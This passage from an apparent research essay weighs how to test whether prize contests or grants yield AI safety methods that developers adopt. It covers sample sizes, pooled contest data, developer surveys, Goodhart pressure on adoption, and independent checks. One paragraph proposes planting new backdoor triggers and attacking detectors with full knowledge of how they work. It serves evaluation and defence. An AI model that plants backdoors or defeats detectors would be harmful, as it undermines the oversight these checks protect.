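In the matched design, each project is a whole contest or a whole grant. At $500,000 each, 400 projects would cost $200 million, about a fifth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. At $50,000 each, they would cost an affordable $20 million, but the study would test only problems small enough to solve for that amount.

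Finer measurement would reduce the number of projects needed. Suppose the influence of projects follows a bell curve, and developers adopt those above a certain level. A scheme would have to shift the whole curve up by 0.44 standard deviations to raise the share adopted from 10% to 20%. If researchers could measure influence exactly, they would need only 2 × 7.84 / 0.44², or about 81 projects in each group, to detect that shift. The four grades of adoption are much cruder, so they would reduce the number by less. They would hardly help if the better scheme only produced a few more great successes.

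The other remedy is to pool results from many contests. *Do Entrepreneurship Policies Work?* combined 460 competitions for new companies in 113 countries, with more than 20,000 entrants, and compared those who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. If each safety contest supplied five narrow winners and five narrow losers, 40 contests would be enough. Organisers would have to save their full rankings, agree on what counts as adoption, and compare each winner only with losers from the same contest.

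### Asking developers where their methods came from

Public documents rarely show which methods protect a model, but somebody at the company knows and could be asked. Mansfield put a similar question to research executives at 76 large American manufacturers. They estimated that without recent academic research, 11% of their new products and 9% of their new processes would have been delayed by at least a year. The share of products was 27% in the drug industry and 1% in the oil industry.

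This wording suits AI safety because respondents address the counterfactual directly. An interviewer could go through a model's safeguards one at a time and ask the company's staff who invented each, how they heard of it, and how long they would have needed to develop a substitute. The interviewer could then ask the inventors whether they would have done the work without the prize or grant, since the company wouldn't know.

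AI practitioners talk to researchers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Balayn, 2026) reviewed 161 studies based on interviews, surveys, workshops and other contact with them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also asked companies detailed questions about safeguards, with a checklist that included keeping records of all internal use of a model for at least 30 days. But only five of nine companies completed the institute's survey for its 2026 index, according to Axios. xAI was among those that didn't. Its model card names three SafeBench winners, so a survey alone would have missed some of the best evidence in favour of that contest.

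Mansfield got answers from all 76 firms, sometimes after considerable negotiation. AI companies might cooperate more if a trusted outsider collected the answers in confidence and published only totals. But there are so few leading developers that readers might still guess which company gave which answer. The answers would also depend on the memory of staff, who may prefer to credit their own company's ideas.

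### Which results would favour which side

The best evidence for contests would come from comparing them with grants on matched problems. If methods from contests were adopted for testing or protection clearly more often than methods from grants at the same cost, funders should hold more contests for problems of that kind. The case would be stronger if many of the adopted contest methods came from people grantmakers had rejected or never heard of.

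The opposite result would favour grants. It would also favour grants if teams had built most of the adopted contest entries before the contest opened, provided that a smaller share of grant winners could have done their work without the money. If narrow winners and narrow losers did equally well, that would count against large prizes but not against contests, because the announcement might have motivated both groups.

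Whether contests or grants work better could also depend on the type of problem. Suppose developers adopt 20% of contest methods and 10% of grant methods when a problem is easy to score, and the reverse when it is hard to score. If each scheme covers equal numbers of both types, both average 15% adoption, and a study that ignored the type of problem would find no difference. If researchers sorted the problems by type in advance, about 400 projects would be enough to detect this reversal. Detecting a 10-point advantage for contests on one type and none on the other would take about 1,600.

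### Adoption is a proxy too

Developers may choose a method because it is cheap or makes them look good. If one detector finds half of all backdoors and adds 1% to the cost of running a model, and another finds 90% but doubles the cost, a company will probably install the first. It may also prefer to publish results from a benchmark on which its model does well. If funders rewarded adoption, Goodhart pressure would push researchers to make their methods cheap and flattering to developers.

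Every adoption study should therefore also test whether the methods work. A separate group would build tests that the methods' developers had never seen, much as Chen and colleagues tested their agents' methods on an unseen benchmark. For backdoor detectors, the group would plant new kinds of triggers and attack each detector with full knowledge of how it worked. The group wouldn't know whether a contest or a grant had funded each detector.

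For benchmarks, the group would check what the score measures. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) shows one way to do this. It audits six tests of whether AI systems can judge safety from a picture and a request together. For example, a question about how to do a backflip is harmless beside a photograph of a gym mat but not beside one of a cliff edge. The paper tries to predict the right answers from features of the image file, such as its size in pixels, and separately tests how well 14 AI models can answer without seeing the pictures. If either shortcut works, a high score may not mean that a model understood the scene.

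The second test could reverse the result of the first. Suppose developers adopt 20 of 100 contest methods and 10 of 100 grant methods, but only 5 of the 20 pass the independent checks, compared with 8 of the 10. Contests would then have produced twice as many adopted methods as grants, but fewer that are both adopted and effective.

The group should also test a random sample of the methods nobody adopted. If those pass as often as the adopted ones, developers are not choosing methods for safety, and a funder shouldn't treat adoption as a sign of safety. If many effective methods sit unused because they cost too much to run, paying engineers to reduce that cost might do more good than funding new methods through competitions or grants.
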